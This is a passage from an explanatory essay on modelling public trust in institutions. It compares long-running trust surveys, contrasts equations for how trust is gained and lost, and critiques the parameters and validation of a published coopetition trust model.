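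As cynics in the model convert skeptics faster, the share of cynics first rises and then falls. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of each group dies each year, and that skeptics unsettle trusters at a net rate of 0.2. If cynics convert skeptics at a rate of 0.05, the population settles at 40 percent cynics. At a rate of 0.1, the share rises to 47 percent, but at 0.4 it falls to 28 percent, and trusters make up two-thirds of the population. The share falls because very persuasive cynics use up the skeptics, and only skeptics can unsettle trusters. Longer lives raise the share of cynics, because new trusters replace them more slowly. With a conversion rate of 0.1 and a death rate of 1 percent instead of 2, cynics rise from 47 to 57 percent.

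These results follow from the assumptions, some of which are doubtful. The institution doesn't appear in the model. A government could falsify its records or reform itself completely, and nothing in the model would change unless the modeler adjusted the rates. In a small population, cynics can also die out by chance, and none can ever appear again because only existing cynics can create new ones.

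Permanent loss of trust is the most extreme form of the proverb. To support it, Meylahn and colleagues cite a study of church membership in Northern Ireland, in which almost nobody who had left the church returned. Leaving a church may be a poor guide to losing trust in a government. In the polls that Bell compiled, the share of Democrats who trusted the federal government rose from 12% in August 2020 to 36% in April 2021. A modeler could treat those Democrats as having been skeptics all along, not cynics, but would then need a way to tell the two apart.

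Gallup's answers offer a rough way to do so. Count people with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence as trusters, those with "some" as skeptics, and those with very little or none as cynics. In June 2026, the results for three institutions were:

| Institution | Trusters | Skeptics | Cynics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools | 27% | 36% | 35% |
| Supreme Court | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Presidency | 27% | 17% | 55% |

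A model that tracks only the share of people who trust each institution would treat these three as identical. But far fewer people hold a middling view of the presidency, so ordinary good conduct might win over fewer people.

It is also unclear whether having very little confidence is the same as active distrust. *Stochastic First Passage to Institutional Distrust Under Informational Turbulence* (2026) treats distrust as a separate disposition, in which people expect that official procedures and explanations do not mean what officials say they mean. Somebody who has never thought about the central bank and somebody who is sure that it lies might both be unwilling to rely on it, in which case both have a trust of zero under the definition used here. That definition is adequate for predicting who will rely on the bank, but predicting who will protest against it requires another variable.

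In most models of a national institution, the stock can be the share of adults who choose a trusting answer to one fixed question about that institution. It runs from 0 to 1, and its flows are shares of adults per year. If the survey uses a numerical scale, the modeler can instead use the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average rating fits the experiments on good and bad news better, because they measured how far ratings moved. But the longest American survey series report only shares.

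### The long survey series

The longest series began in 1958, when the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, started asking how much of the time people could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. That year 73% answered "just about always" or "most of the time", and the figure peaked at 77% in 1964. Bell's compilation adds polls by Pew, Gallup, news organizations and others that used the question. In September 2025 the figure was 17%, with 2% answering "just about always" and 15% "most of the time". The question's major weakness is that "the government in Washington" could mean the president, Congress or the whole civil service. The source of the data has also changed, since the compilation's last reading from the election study is from 2012 and every reading since 2015 is from Pew.

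For Gallup's Confidence in Institutions series, interviewers read out a list of institutions and ask how much confidence people have in each one: a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* gives an average of 27% in June 2026 for the 14 institutions covered every year since 1993, one point above the record low in 2023. The average for nine institutions tracked since 1979 is also 27%. Both lists mix public bodies with private ones, such as banks and newspapers, so neither average measures trust in government.

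The Gallup average fits the proverb better than most survey data do. It has fallen in several steep drops, and the recoveries have rarely reached earlier highs. As in Europe after the Great Recession, the cause could be speed asymmetry, path dependence or institutions that kept getting worse. But some individual series have also risen quickly. Confidence in the medical system jumped from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, then took two years to fall back to 38%. Confidence in the presidency rose from 26% to 51% in the year Barack Obama took office.

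The Edelman Trust Barometer covers more countries. In *Edelman CEO*, Richard Edelman (2025), the firm's chief executive, traces the survey to the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, which made the firm curious about how people saw nongovernmental organizations compared with business, government and the media. Respondents rate how much they trust each institution "to do what is right" on a nine-point scale, and the firm counts the top four points as trust. On average across the 28 countries, 53% trusted their government in late 2025. The series has at least one known break, in France, where the firm replaced the index scores for 2021 to 2023 with model estimates because of an inconsistent translation. The firm also advises companies on their reputations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

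One of Edelman's other questions is unusually useful for a stock model because it separates gains from losses. In 27 countries, 95% of people said major events of the past five years had affected their trust in people or institutions. Of these, 40% reported losing trust in national government leaders and 24% reported gaining it, though people may misremember such changes.

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1973 how much confidence they have in the *people running* each institution, which is closer to a judgment of leaders than of the institution itself. The survey interviewed people mainly face to face until 2018 but moved mostly online during the pandemic, so any change in trust between 2018 and 2021 is mixed up with the change in method.

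Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, asks whether people "tend to trust" each institution or tend not to, so it doesn't record degrees of trust. Its average for the European Union also changes when countries join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The OECD's trust survey has the best scale for a modeler, from 0 to 10, but it began only in 2021 and so provides very few data points over time.

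| Series | Answers counted as trust | Start and frequency | Sample | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election study question, compiled by Bell | "Just about always" or "most of the time" | 1958; irregular, often several polls a year since 1976 | American adults, various pollsters | 17% (September 2025) |
| Gallup, Confidence in Institutions | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" | 1973; yearly since 1993 | 1,001 American adults by telephone in 2026 | 27%, average of 14 institutions (June 2026) |
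| General Social Survey | "A great deal" | 1973; now every two years | American adults, formerly in person | Under 10% for Congress (2018) |
| Eurobarometer | "Tend to trust" | Trust in national institutions since the 1990s; usually twice a year | About 1,000 people in most countries, mainly in person | About a third for national governments (2024) |
| OECD trust survey | 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10 | 2021; every two years | About 2,000 people in most countries, mainly online | 39% for national governments (2023) |
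| Edelman | Top four points of nine | Around 2000; yearly | About 1,200 people per country, online | 53% for governments, average of 28 countries (late 2025) |

### Reading a percentage as a level of trust

The 17% is the share of people above a cut-point, the line between the answers that count as trust and those that don't, so it would be a mistake to enter it into a model as a trust level of 0.17. Moving the line can change the figure a lot. If "some" confidence counted as trust, Gallup's figure for Congress would be 43% instead of 9%.

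The cut-point also affects how large a change appears. Between 2025 and 2026, most of the movement in Americans' confidence in large technology companies took place below Gallup's usual cut-point. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence fell by 4 points, from 24% to 20%, while the share with very little or none rose by 9 points, from 32% to 41%.

Counting only people whose trust is above a cut-point can make gains and losses look unequal when they aren't. Suppose that people's trust follows a bell curve with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and that a survey counts only people above 0.80, who make up 11.5 percent of the public. If good news raises everyone's trust by 0.10, the percentage rises by 9.7 points, but if bad news lowers everyone's trust by 0.10, it falls by only 6.0. With a cut-point of 0.20, the percentage starts at 88.5, and the same news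 produces a gain of 6.0 points or a loss of 9.7. People react equally to good and bad news in both cases. A modeler who compares rises and falls in a percentage should therefore check how far the percentage is from 50, because a high one exaggerates losses relative to gains and a low one exaggerates gains relative to losses.

Partisanship creates a different problem, because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans can partly cancel out in the overall figure. Since the 1970s, as Bell notes, supporters of the president's party have trusted the federal government more than its opponents have. Between August 2020 and April 2021, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, Democrats' trust rose by 24 points and Republicans' fell by 19, so the overall figure rose by only 4. These shifts reversed when Trump returned to office.

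Some of this may be real trust, since a new president does change what the government is likely to do. But the swing also appears in institutions that no president runs. Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low* found that average confidence in nine public and private institutions was unchanged in 2025, at 28%, but Democrats' confidence had fallen by 5 points and Republicans' had risen by 9. Banks and churches are unlikely to have changed how they treat the two parties suddenly enough to explain this difference.

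A modeler can remove much of the swing by comparing years in which the same party held the presidency. In February 2006, under George W. Bush, Pew found that 53% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats trusted the federal government. By September 2025, under another Republican president, the figures had dropped to 26% and 9%. Trust roughly halved in both parties, which a change in the president's party can't explain. This comparison is much more informative about a stock that is supposed to change slowly than the rise and fall around each election.

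Different pollsters can also get different answers to the same question. For mid-October 2008, Bell lists 31% from the election study and 17% from CBS and the *New York Times*. The listed dates are only two days apart, but the election study's date must be a placeholder for interviews that went on for weeks, because the table gives October 15 for that study in 13 separate years. With a financial crisis under way, opinion may have changed during those weeks. Yet the election study was also 8 points higher than a CBS/*New York Times* poll in the fall of 1996. One possible reason is the survey's mode, meaning how people answer it. The election study traditionally sent interviewers to people's homes, while the news organizations telephoned, and people may be more polite about the government to someone sitting in front of them. Earlier questions in an interview can also affect the answers.

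Joining such series together can produce changes in trust that never happened. The election study found 55% trust in October 2002, and a CBS/*New York Times* poll found 36% the following July. A modeler who connected those two results would see a loss of 19 points in nine months. But the news organizations' own polls had shown 38% in September 2002, so by their measure trust fell 2 points.

Smoothing the data doesn't solve this. Bell's trend line is mostly an average of three neighboring polls, which puts trust at 44% in January 2001, although that month's poll found 31%. Because the average includes a poll from October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, trust appears to rise eight months before the event that probably caused the change. Smoothing also shrinks that year's 24-point rise to 10 points. The individual polls are therefore better for estimating how fast trust can change.

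One way to handle these problems is to keep the stock separate from the survey answer and write an equation that connects them:

reported share = share who trust + effect of question and mode + effect of who is president + sampling error

Sampling error is the chance variation from interviewing a thousand people instead of everyone. The other two effects don't shrink as samples get larger. Where surveys overlap, modelers can estimate the differences between them, as the pooled study did, but they can't determine by comparing surveys which question measures the "true" level of trust.

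### Two starting values for one government

Suppose a simulation of trust in the American government starts in the fall of 2025. Pew's figure from late September gives a starting value of 0.17. Edelman's American figure, from interviews between October 23 and November 18, gives 0.39.

The difference in questions probably explains most of the gap. An American who trusts Washington "only some of the time" doesn't count as trusting in Pew's figure, but might well give the government a 6 out of 9, which Edelman counts as trust. Edelman also asks about "government" in general, so some people may have thought of their state or city. The government shut down on October 1, between the two surveys, and reopened on November 12, but a shutdown seems more likely to lower trust than to more than double it.

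In the earlier bathtub example, trust moves toward 0.24 with a time constant of 12 years, so the choice of survey determines whether the model predicts a recovery or a decline for the same government. Trust rises to 0.21 after 12 years if it starts from one survey's value of 0.17, but falls to 0.30 if it starts from the other's 0.39.

A value of 0.24 means different things in the two surveys. A modeler can avoid confusing them by taking the starting value, the gain and the long-run level from a single series. The choice of series may then matter less for the speed of change. If one survey's figures were always a fixed number of points above the other's, or a fixed multiple of them, both would give the same time constant.

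The modeler needs to tie any trust threshold to a particular survey question, and ideally to evidence about how people who gave each answer behaved. Suppose people in the model stop complying with the government once trust drops below 0.30. The United States is far below that threshold by Pew's measure and well above it by Edelman's.

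## Writing the equations for gain and loss

To calculate how trust changes from its starting value, the modeler needs equations for gain and loss, and there are several reasonable ways to write them. The different versions can look almost identical on a graph of one scandal and its aftermath, because in all of them trust drops steeply and climbs back slowly. The differences appear when the institution's conduct varies from year to year, or when trust starts low instead of high.

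### Two time constants

The simplest form is the gap-closing equation with two speeds:

dT/dt = (P − T) / τ

Here T is trust, dT/dt is its rate of change per year, and τ is the time constant. P is perceived performance, or how well the public thinks the institution is doing, on the same 0 to 1 scale as T. For illustration, suppose τ is 6 years when P is above T and 2 years when P is below it.

While P stays constant, the equation has an exact solution:

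gap after t years = starting gap × e^(−t/τ)

The gap between trust and perceived performance has a half-life of 4.2 years when trust is rising and 1.4 years when it is falling. Suppose both start at 0.60, and performance drops to 0.40 for two years before returning to 0.60. Trust falls to 0.47 in those two years. Two years after performance recovers, trust is back to only 0.51, and it doesn't get within 0.01 of its original level until about 15 years after the recovery.

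In this form, trust falls faster than it rises. Like any model with a single stock of trust, it has no path dependence. If P stays constant, trust ends up at P regardless of what the institution did in the past.

The form also introduces an impact asymmetry that the modeler may not have intended. Suppose trust and performance both stand at 0.50, and a bad event lowers perceived performance by 0.20 for six months. Trust falls by 0.044. A good event that raises perceived performance by 0.20 for the same period adds only 0.016, so the bad event has 2.8 times the effect. That is higher than any average ratio that experimenters have measured for institutions. The ratio grows afterward, because the loss fades with a time constant of 6 years and the gain with one of 2. Multiplying each effect by its time constant, as before, gives a total of 0.27 for the bad event and 0.03 for the good one. A modeler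 who picks 6 and 2 from the shape of a survey graph has also assumed that a bad half-year has about eight times the total effect of a good one.

P is a separate variable from trustworthiness and needs its own equation. If the public notices bad acts more often than good ones, the modeler should represent this in the equation for P. Putting it in the time constants would make trust fall faster even in a country where the press reported everything.

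### Why variability alone lowers trust

Suppose perceived performance alternates between 0.60 and 0.40, with equal time at each, and switches so quickly that trust hardly changes between switches. Trust settles below the average performance of 0.50 because it is lost faster than it is gained.

It doesn't. At a trust level of 0.50, both gaps are 0.10. The good spells raise trust at a rate of 0.10/6, or about 0.017 a year, and the bad spells lower it at 0.10/2, or 0.05 a year, so trust falls. As it falls, the gap up to 0.60 widens and the gap down to 0.40 narrows. The two rates match when trust reaches 0.45, since 0.15/6 and 0.05/2 are both 0.025. For fast, even switching, the general result is:

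shortfall in trust = half the swing × (τ up − τ down) / (τ up + τ down)

In the example, half the swing is 0.10 and the fraction is 4/8, so the shortfall is 0.05. If performance swings from 0.30 to 0.70 with the same time constants, the shortfall is 0.10 and trust settles at 0.40. With equal time constants, the fraction is zero and trust settles at average performance, however much performance varies.

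The shortfall arises because trust responds to each bad spell faster than to the good spell that cancels it out, even though nobody in this example has become less competent or less honest on average. The shortfall is smaller when performance switches slowly enough for trust to catch up. Trust averages 0.455 if performance switches every four years, perhaps because two parties of unequal ability take turns in office, and 0.48 if it switches every twenty years.

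The effect also occurs when performance takes more than two values. If performance fluctuates rapidly and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, trust settles about 0.044 below average performance. A modeler who adds random noise to perceived performance for realism therefore also lowers the level of trust, and a reader might look for a social cause. Rerunning the model with equal time constants will show how much of the shortfall comes from the noise.

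If real publics work this way, an institution could raise trust just by becoming more predictable. The equation assumes this effect, so it can't provide evidence for it. An observed trust level of 0.45 fits steady performance of 0.45 and erratic performance averaging 0.50 equally well.

### Gains and losses from events

The second form updates trust after each event. The simplest version gives good events a fixed weight and bad events a larger one. This represents impact asymmetry directly, but enough events of one kind will push trust above 1 or below 0. Modelers usually prevent this by making each gain proportional to the room left for trust to rise (1 − T) and each loss proportional to the current level of trust (T).

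Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, give a fully specified model of this kind. It concerns organizations that cooperate and compete at the same time, such as carmakers that share parts, so applying it to the public and a government is a modeler's own extension. With their typical parameter values, the equations for one period are:

gain = 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R)

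loss = 0.30 × s × T × (1 + 0.5 × D)

The signal s is the size of the event, from 0 to 1. R is the remembered damage from past violations, and D, also between 0 and 1, is how heavily one party depends on the other. Both can wait. With R and D at zero, a full-size event (s = 1) has these effects:

| Trust before the event | Gain from a good event | Loss from a bad event | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
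| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 12 |

The ratio of loss to gain is 3T/(1 − T), so the threefold asymmetry that Pant and Yu describe, based on 0.30 being three times 0.10, holds only when trust is exactly 0.5. Below 0.25, good events have more effect than bad ones. For the American government, the ratio is 0.6 at Pew's starting value of 0.17 and 1.9 at Edelman's 0.39. Whether good or bad news has more effect therefore depends on which survey question is used.

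The evidence is mixed on whether the ratio realistically rises with trust. In the studies of prior attitudes, bad news outweighed good for the distrusted nuclear industry, while good news outweighed bad for the better-liked pharmaceutical industry, which is the reverse of what this equation predicts. But the friendly police visits in New Haven had the strongest effect on people who started with the most negative views, as the equation would predict. A modeler shouldn't let this relationship be set by accident through the factors (1 − T) and T, which were included only to keep trust between 0 and 1.

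A modeler who wants the same ratio at every level can multiply the gain and the loss by the same factor, T × (1 − T). With weights of 0.2 and 0.6, a good event at a trust level of 0.5 still adds 0.05 and a bad one still removes 0.15. At 0.8 the changes are 0.032 and 0.096, so the ratio remains 3. However, events barely change trust near either end of the scale. An institution that everyone trusts would lose very little trust after almost any scandal, which is hard to believe.

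### How steady conduct leads to extremes

In Pant and Yu's model, steady conduct leads to one of two extremes, whereas in the first form a mediocre institution ends up with a mediocre level of trust. The signal compares conduct with a baseline, which is what people expect based on contracts, norms or past behavior. If conduct stays slightly above the baseline, every period brings a small gain and no loss, so trust climbs toward 1, and if it stays slightly below, trust falls toward 0. The distance from the baseline affects only how fast trust changes. With no remembered damage, trust rises with a time constant of 100 periods under a steady signal of 0.1 and 10 periods under a steady signal of 1.

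The baseline therefore matters a lot in this form, and it is the hardest part to measure. If an office answers letters in ten days, everybody will eventually trust it if they expect eleven, and nobody will if they expect nine. Pant and Yu suggest asking the people concerned what they expect, and they allow the baseline to change as norms do. If expectations catch up with conduct, the signal shrinks to zero and trust stops changing. That may be more realistic than trust always moving toward 0 or 1, but it adds another time constant to estimate.

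Trust can also take levels in between when conduct varies. If full-size good and bad events alternate, and nobody remembers past violations, trust settles into a cycle between 0.19 and 0.27. If gains and losses had the same weight, whether 0.10 or 0.30, the cycle would center on 0.5. So variability lowers trust here too, for much the same reason as before.

*Trust Dynamics*, the online documentation for software based on the model, reports a more dramatic example from a benchmark of 20 algorithms. One that cooperated at a constant level finished with 98.7% trust, and one that cooperated at random finished with 7.1%. Their average levels of cooperation were much closer, at 55.0% and 47.7%. The documentation attributes the constant algorithm's success to its consistency, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate consistency because the averages also differ. That difference could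 be decisive in this model if the baseline lies between the two averages, because even a steady algorithm would lose all trust if it stayed just below the baseline.

Pant and Yu calculate the signal with the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out for large deviations, so even an extreme event has a limited effect. A breach one unit below the baseline gives a signal of 0.76, and a breach three units below gives 0.995. By these equations, the three-unit breach removes 30 percent of existing trust, while three one-unit breaches remove a total of 54 percent. Pant and Yu consider such cumulative damage realistic, and in their simulations several small violations typically do about twice as much harm as one equivalent large one. This may be right for business partners who deal with each other every week. For a government, it would mean that three minor lapses do more damage than one enormous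 scandal, and a modeler who doubts that should choose a different function.

### A second stock for remembered violations

To represent path dependence, Pant and Yu add a second stock, R, for remembered damage. A violation of size s raises R by 0.60 × s × (1 − R), and R decays by 3 percent per period. One full-size violation raises R from 0 to 0.60, and R then takes about 23 periods to halve.

R then affects trust through the factor (1 − R) in the gain. This factor slows recovery but doesn't limit how far trust can recover, although Pant and Yu call it a trust ceiling and write that it prevents damaged relationships from returning to their original state. If R were stuck at 0.60, the gain would be 0.04 × (1 − T) instead of 0.10 × (1 − T). The time constant of recovery would rise from 10 periods to 25, but the gain would stay positive as long as trust was below 1, so trust would still head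 toward the same level. R actually decays, so even the slowing wears off. In this version, the second stock adds to the speed asymmetry by making recovery especially slow just after a violation.

A real ceiling needs a different equation, which appears in later work from the same research program. A 2026 companion paper on reciprocity, also titled *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, gives the gain as 0.10 × s × (1 − R − T), or zero if trust is already above 1 − R. It attributes this equation to the trust paper, but the 2025 version of that paper has the multiplied form. The software in *Trust Dynamics* has a third version that omits the zero rule, so the gain is negative and a good act lowers trust whenever trust is above the ceiling.

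These differences are easy to miss on the page and large in a simulation. Suppose trust stands at 0.80, one full-size violation cuts it to 0.56, and the offender then behaves perfectly, with s = 1 in every period:

| Gain in each period of good conduct | What happens after the violation | Periods until trust is back at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 × (1 − T), no memory | Trust climbs at once | 8 |
| 0.10 × (1 − T) × (1 − R) | Trust climbs at once, but more slowly | About 15 |
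| 0.10 × (1 − R − T), never below zero | Trust stays at 0.56 for 11 periods, then climbs | 48 |
| 0.10 × (1 − R − T), no lower limit | Trust slips to 0.51 over 7 periods, then climbs | 48 |

Trust recovers fully in all four. Even a real ceiling is temporary if memory fades, because the ceiling rises as R decays. Recovery stays permanently incomplete only if the modeler makes at least part of R permanent. Whether the public ever forgets is a separate assumption that is worth stating openly, because it determines whether the model contains lasting damage or just a long delay in recovery.

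For institutions, it may be simpler to subtract the earlier penalty for remembered violations from P in the first form:

dT/dt = (P − c × R − T) / τ

The constant c sets how much remembered violations, R, lower the level that trust moves toward. If perceived performance is 0.60, R is 0.5 and c is 0.2, trust moves toward 0.50 instead of 0.60. If memory has a time constant of 20 years, half of that penalty remains after 14 years. The modeler can also choose which events add to R. In the laboratory, trust failed to recover fully only after deception, so it would be reasonable to include cover-ups and leave out honest errors.

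### Parameters reported as findings

Pant and Yu tested their model with 78,125 combinations of parameter values, using five values for each of seven parameters. They report three robust patterns across these runs: bad events outweigh good ones, recovery is incomplete, and damage accumulates. The calculations behind the first two claims don't support them.

Pant and Yu define the "negativity ratio" of a run as the loss parameter divided by the gain parameter. They gave the gain parameter five values (0.05, 0.075, 0.10, 0.125 and 0.15) and the loss parameter five values exactly three times as large (0.15, 0.225, 0.30, 0.375 and 0.45). The 25 possible pairs give ratios from 1 to 9, with a median of 3 and a mean of 3.48. The paper reports the same range and median, and a mean of 3.47. The threefold asymmetry therefore follows from the parameter values the modelers chose, and no simulation could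 have given a different result.

The asymmetry is not built into the structure of the model, since one pair of parameter values for gain and loss (0.15 and 0.15) has a ratio of 1. The paper nevertheless treats the median ratio of 3 as confirmation that it is. The paper also reports that the best combinations from a search of parameter values have a ratio of exactly 3, but this doesn't confirm the claim either, because one goal of the search was to get as close as possible to 3.

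The effect of dependence is another example. Pant and Yu report that parties who depend heavily on a partner lose trust about 27 percent faster after a violation. That figure comes from the loss equation, which multiplies the loss by 1.40 for a highly dependent party (D = 0.8) and by 1.10 for a less dependent one (D = 0.2), a ratio of 1.27. People who rely on a benefits office for their rent may well react more strongly to its failures than people who never deal with it, but these runs provide no evidence either way.

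The simulation did produce a result for recovery that wasn't simply an input. Pant and Yu measured trust after 35 periods of good conduct following a severe violation, as a share of its level before the violation. By their definition, a value above 1 means complete recovery. The median was 1.11, or 111 percent, and more than three-quarters of the runs came out above 1, so recovery is normally complete and trust ends up higher than before. The equation should produce this result, since steady good conduct drives trust toward a level of 1 from wherever it started. Yet the text describes these results as consistently incomplete recovery, and elsewhere the paper gives the maximum recovery after a severe violation as 54 percent, although the lowest recovery in the table of results, across all 78,125 runs, is 79 percent. The 2026 companion paper, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*,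 repeats the 54 percent figure.

*Trust Dynamics* offers a better defense. Without the violation, trust would have kept rising during those 35 periods, so the offender still ends up worse off than it would have been. This comparison is fair, and a modeler might well prefer it. But the documentation also calls the shortfall permanent, and in the 2025 equations it isn't. In the example that started at 0.80, trust after 35 periods of good conduct is 0.95 with the violation and above 0.99 without it. Both values are approaching 1, so the difference between them keeps shrinking.

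Pant and Yu cite Slovic for the finding that trust erodes about three times faster than it builds, but Slovic measured no such rate. The students' average ratings of imagined news had a ratio of only about 1.5. A modeler can assume a ratio of 3 and see what follows, but should label it as an assumption.

The label matters because other people reuse the number. The revised version of the trust paper, retitled *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, drops the medians from its abstract but still reports the "robust emergence of negativity bias". *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of 20 simulated environments for testing AI agents that learn by trial and error, builds the threefold ratio into its trust environments and recommends its constants to behavioral scientists who want to base their models on published values. Anyone who follows that advice will believe that the ratio comes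 from an experiment.

### The Renault–Nissan test

Pant and Yu also compared their model with the real alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan. Renault bought 36.8 percent of a nearly bankrupt Nissan in 1999 and sent the executive Carlos Ghosn to turn it around. The companies worked together closely until November 2018, when Ghosn's arrest in Tokyo on charges of financial misconduct set off a crisis. The case is a sensible choice because it has a long rise, a sudden collapse and several years of attempted repair.

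The simulation covers 80 periods of about three months each, in five phases. Pant and Yu used histories and press accounts to choose a level of conduct for each phase, such as 2 units above the baseline for the good years from 2002 and 3 units below it for the crisis. They chose the other parameters from the same accounts. Simulated trust rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 in the first three years, stays near 1 until 2018, falls to 0.15 within four quarters and climbs back to 0.45 by 2025.

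They gave the result 49 points out of 60, or 81.7 percent. The points break down as follows:

- 10 of 15 for matching the documented state of trust
- 15 of 15 for predicting behavior
- 15 of 15 for showing the expected mechanisms
- 9 of 15 for matching the outcome

Pant and Yu awarded the points themselves. *Coopetition-Gym v1* later says that two independent analysts used a rubric to score this case and three others, but the 2025 paper mentions no such analysts and lists a study with several coders as future work.

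Independent scorers would have helped only a little, because the model could hardly have failed to earn 25 of the points. The 15 points for behavior go to phases in which trust rose when conduct was above the baseline and fell when it was below, which the equations guarantee whatever happened at Renault or Nissan. Five of the points for mechanisms require trust to fall at least 1.5 times as fast as it rises, and the model's loss parameter is three times its gain parameter. Five more require remembered damage to exceed 0.3, and a single full-size violation takes it to 0.60.

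There was little evidence to check the remaining points against, because nobody measured trust between the two companies. Pant and Yu acknowledge this and deducted points for it. They also report a statistical test in which average trust differed significantly between the phases (p < 0.0001). But that test compares simulated numbers with each other, and they differ because the modelers entered different conduct for each phase.

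*Trust Dynamics* reports the same score, 49 out of 60, for a simulation with yearly steps, a different starting level of trust, a different scoring scheme, and parameters of 0.08 and 0.32, a ratio of 4. If ratios of 3 and 4 produce the same score, a modeler can't use the score to tell which ratio is right.

The test can't show that past violations limit recovery, either. The paper's graph shows trust rising beneath a ceiling drawn at 1 − 0.6R, but the text defines the ceiling as 1 − R. By that definition, the ceiling just after the crisis would be about 0.05, and simulated trust was already three times as high. Trust is also still rising slowly when the simulation ends in 2025. If both companies kept up the good conduct of the final phase, the printed equations would take trust past 0.90 about eight years later.

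Pant and Yu acknowledge some of these limits, noting that the model explains a known history and didn't predict anything. They describe a better test, which is to set the parameters using the years up to 2010 and then check whether the model gets the later years right. Unlike many modelers, they also publish their equations and parameter values in enough detail for others to find the problems. Separating present trust from remembered violations is a good idea regardless of the score.

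### Models with sudden jumps

In the first form, trust changes smoothly, and even a disaster takes time to work through. Some modelers prefer to let trust jump. Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust*, model the trust that one player in a money game places in another:

trust at time t = starting trust + steady trend + everyday noise + sum of all jumps so far

Jumps arrive at random, at an average rate the modeler chooses, and their sizes follow a bell curve. If the average jump is negative, shocks tend to reduce trust. The modeler can therefore represent impact asymmetry by making bad jumps bigger or more frequent than good ones.

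The model is seriously flawed as a model of a stock because nothing keeps trust within bounds. In the scenario of declining trust, trust starts at 0.7, the trend is −0.02 per unit of time, and jumps averaging −0.2 arrive at a rate of 0.8. The expected change is −0.02 − 0.16 = −0.18 per unit of time, so average trust falls below zero after about four units. In another scenario, which has no trend and jumps that average zero, Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji show one path that drops below −1 and interpret it as a complete erosion of trust. A value of −1 is hard to interpret on a scale where 0.5 means handing over half of one's money.

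The equation also has no memory, although Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji present long-term memory as one of its strengths. By their definition of this type of process, each change is independent of all earlier changes. Earlier jumps stay in the total forever, but they don't affect how the next event changes trust, so a person who has just suffered five betrayals reacts to a kindness as anyone else would. The equation has no feedback loop to bring trust back toward the level that conduct deserves. The four scenarios are simulations with invented parameters, and the paper doesn't compare them with any data.

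Jumps can still be useful when added to one of the other forms. A modeler could keep the gap-closing equation for ordinary years and let a rare shock remove a fraction of existing trust, so that trust can't fall below zero. Most surveys can't show whether this is better than a large, brief loss flow. For example, the sharp rise in Americans' trust in their government in 2001 could have been a jump in one week or a climb over several months. The two are the same in a simulation with yearly steps.

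### The forms compared

A modeler can combine these forms, for example by letting events change perceived performance and letting trust adjust to it with two time constants. But each addition introduces more parameters, which require their own data to estimate.

| Form | Meaning of asymmetry | Parameters | Behavior | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-closing with two time constants | Speed asymmetry | Time constants for rise and fall | Settles at perceived performance if that is steady, and below its average if it varies | A regular trust survey and a separate measure of perceived performance, covering at least one fall and one recovery |
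| Events, with gain proportional to 1 − T and loss to T | Impact asymmetry that grows with trust | Weights for good and bad events, baseline for conduct | Steady conduct leads to full trust or none | A dated list of good and bad events rated for size, with trust measured before and after each |
| Events, with both changes proportional to T × (1 − T) | Impact asymmetry with a constant ratio | The same | Events have little effect near 0 and 1 | The same, from institutions with high and low trust |
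| Remembered violations that multiply the gain by 1 − R | Extra speed asymmetry after a violation | Damage per violation, rate of forgetting | Slower recovery, but a complete one | Recoveries after violations, compared with recoveries from ordinary bad performance |
| Remembered violations that lower the ceiling or the target | Path dependence | The same, plus the weight of the penalty | Recovery falls short for as long as people remember | Decades of surveys after a violation, with records of conduct and of any deception |
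| Random jumps | Impact asymmetry, if bad jumps are larger or more frequent | Rate, average size and spread of the jumps | Sudden changes; leaves the scale unless the modeler adds limits | Polls taken every week or so around major shocks |

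## How avoiding an institution keeps distrust in place

People who stop trusting an institution often stop dealing with it, like the traveler in Sterman's example who never flies with the same airline again. All of these equations assume instead that people keep responding to the institution's conduct. Slovic listed this loss of contact among his reasons for the asymmetry. Losing contact can make trust recover slowly even if people give good and bad news the same weight.

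### Learning only about the people one trusts

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, had participants watch short videos of strangers and decide whether to trust each one in a game for money. The details below come from Dean's *The Trust Gap*, a psychologist's summary of the study. The study had 120 participants and 56 videos. A participant could keep €7.50 or hand it over. If they handed it over, it grew to €30, and the stranger either returned half or kept everything. Participants also estimated whether each stranger would share.

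Afterward, one group learned what every stranger had decided, including the strangers they hadn't trusted. Another learned only about those they had trusted, as usually happens in life. A third group got no feedback.

Participants estimated that 52 percent of strangers would share money handed to them, but 80 percent were willing to, and paying participants for accurate estimates didn't remove the error. When participants received feedback on every stranger, including those they hadn't trusted, their estimate rose to 71 percent and they handed over the money 70.1 percent of the time. Those who learned only about the people they had trusted remained more cynical, as did those who learned nothing.

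Participants were probably cynical before they saw any feedback, so the experiment shows that selective feedback can keep an underestimate in place, not that it creates one. The underestimate may have started for another reason, and Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions the theory that people assume the worst to avoid serious mistakes. It is a little surprising that selective feedback didn't reduce the underestimate more, since most of the strangers whom participants trusted presumably shared the money. Participants may have attributed this to their own skill at recognizing honest people.

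Each video showed a new person, so participants who refused one stranger could still learn from the next. Someone who stops dealing with an institution can no longer learn from experience with it, so the effect should be stronger.

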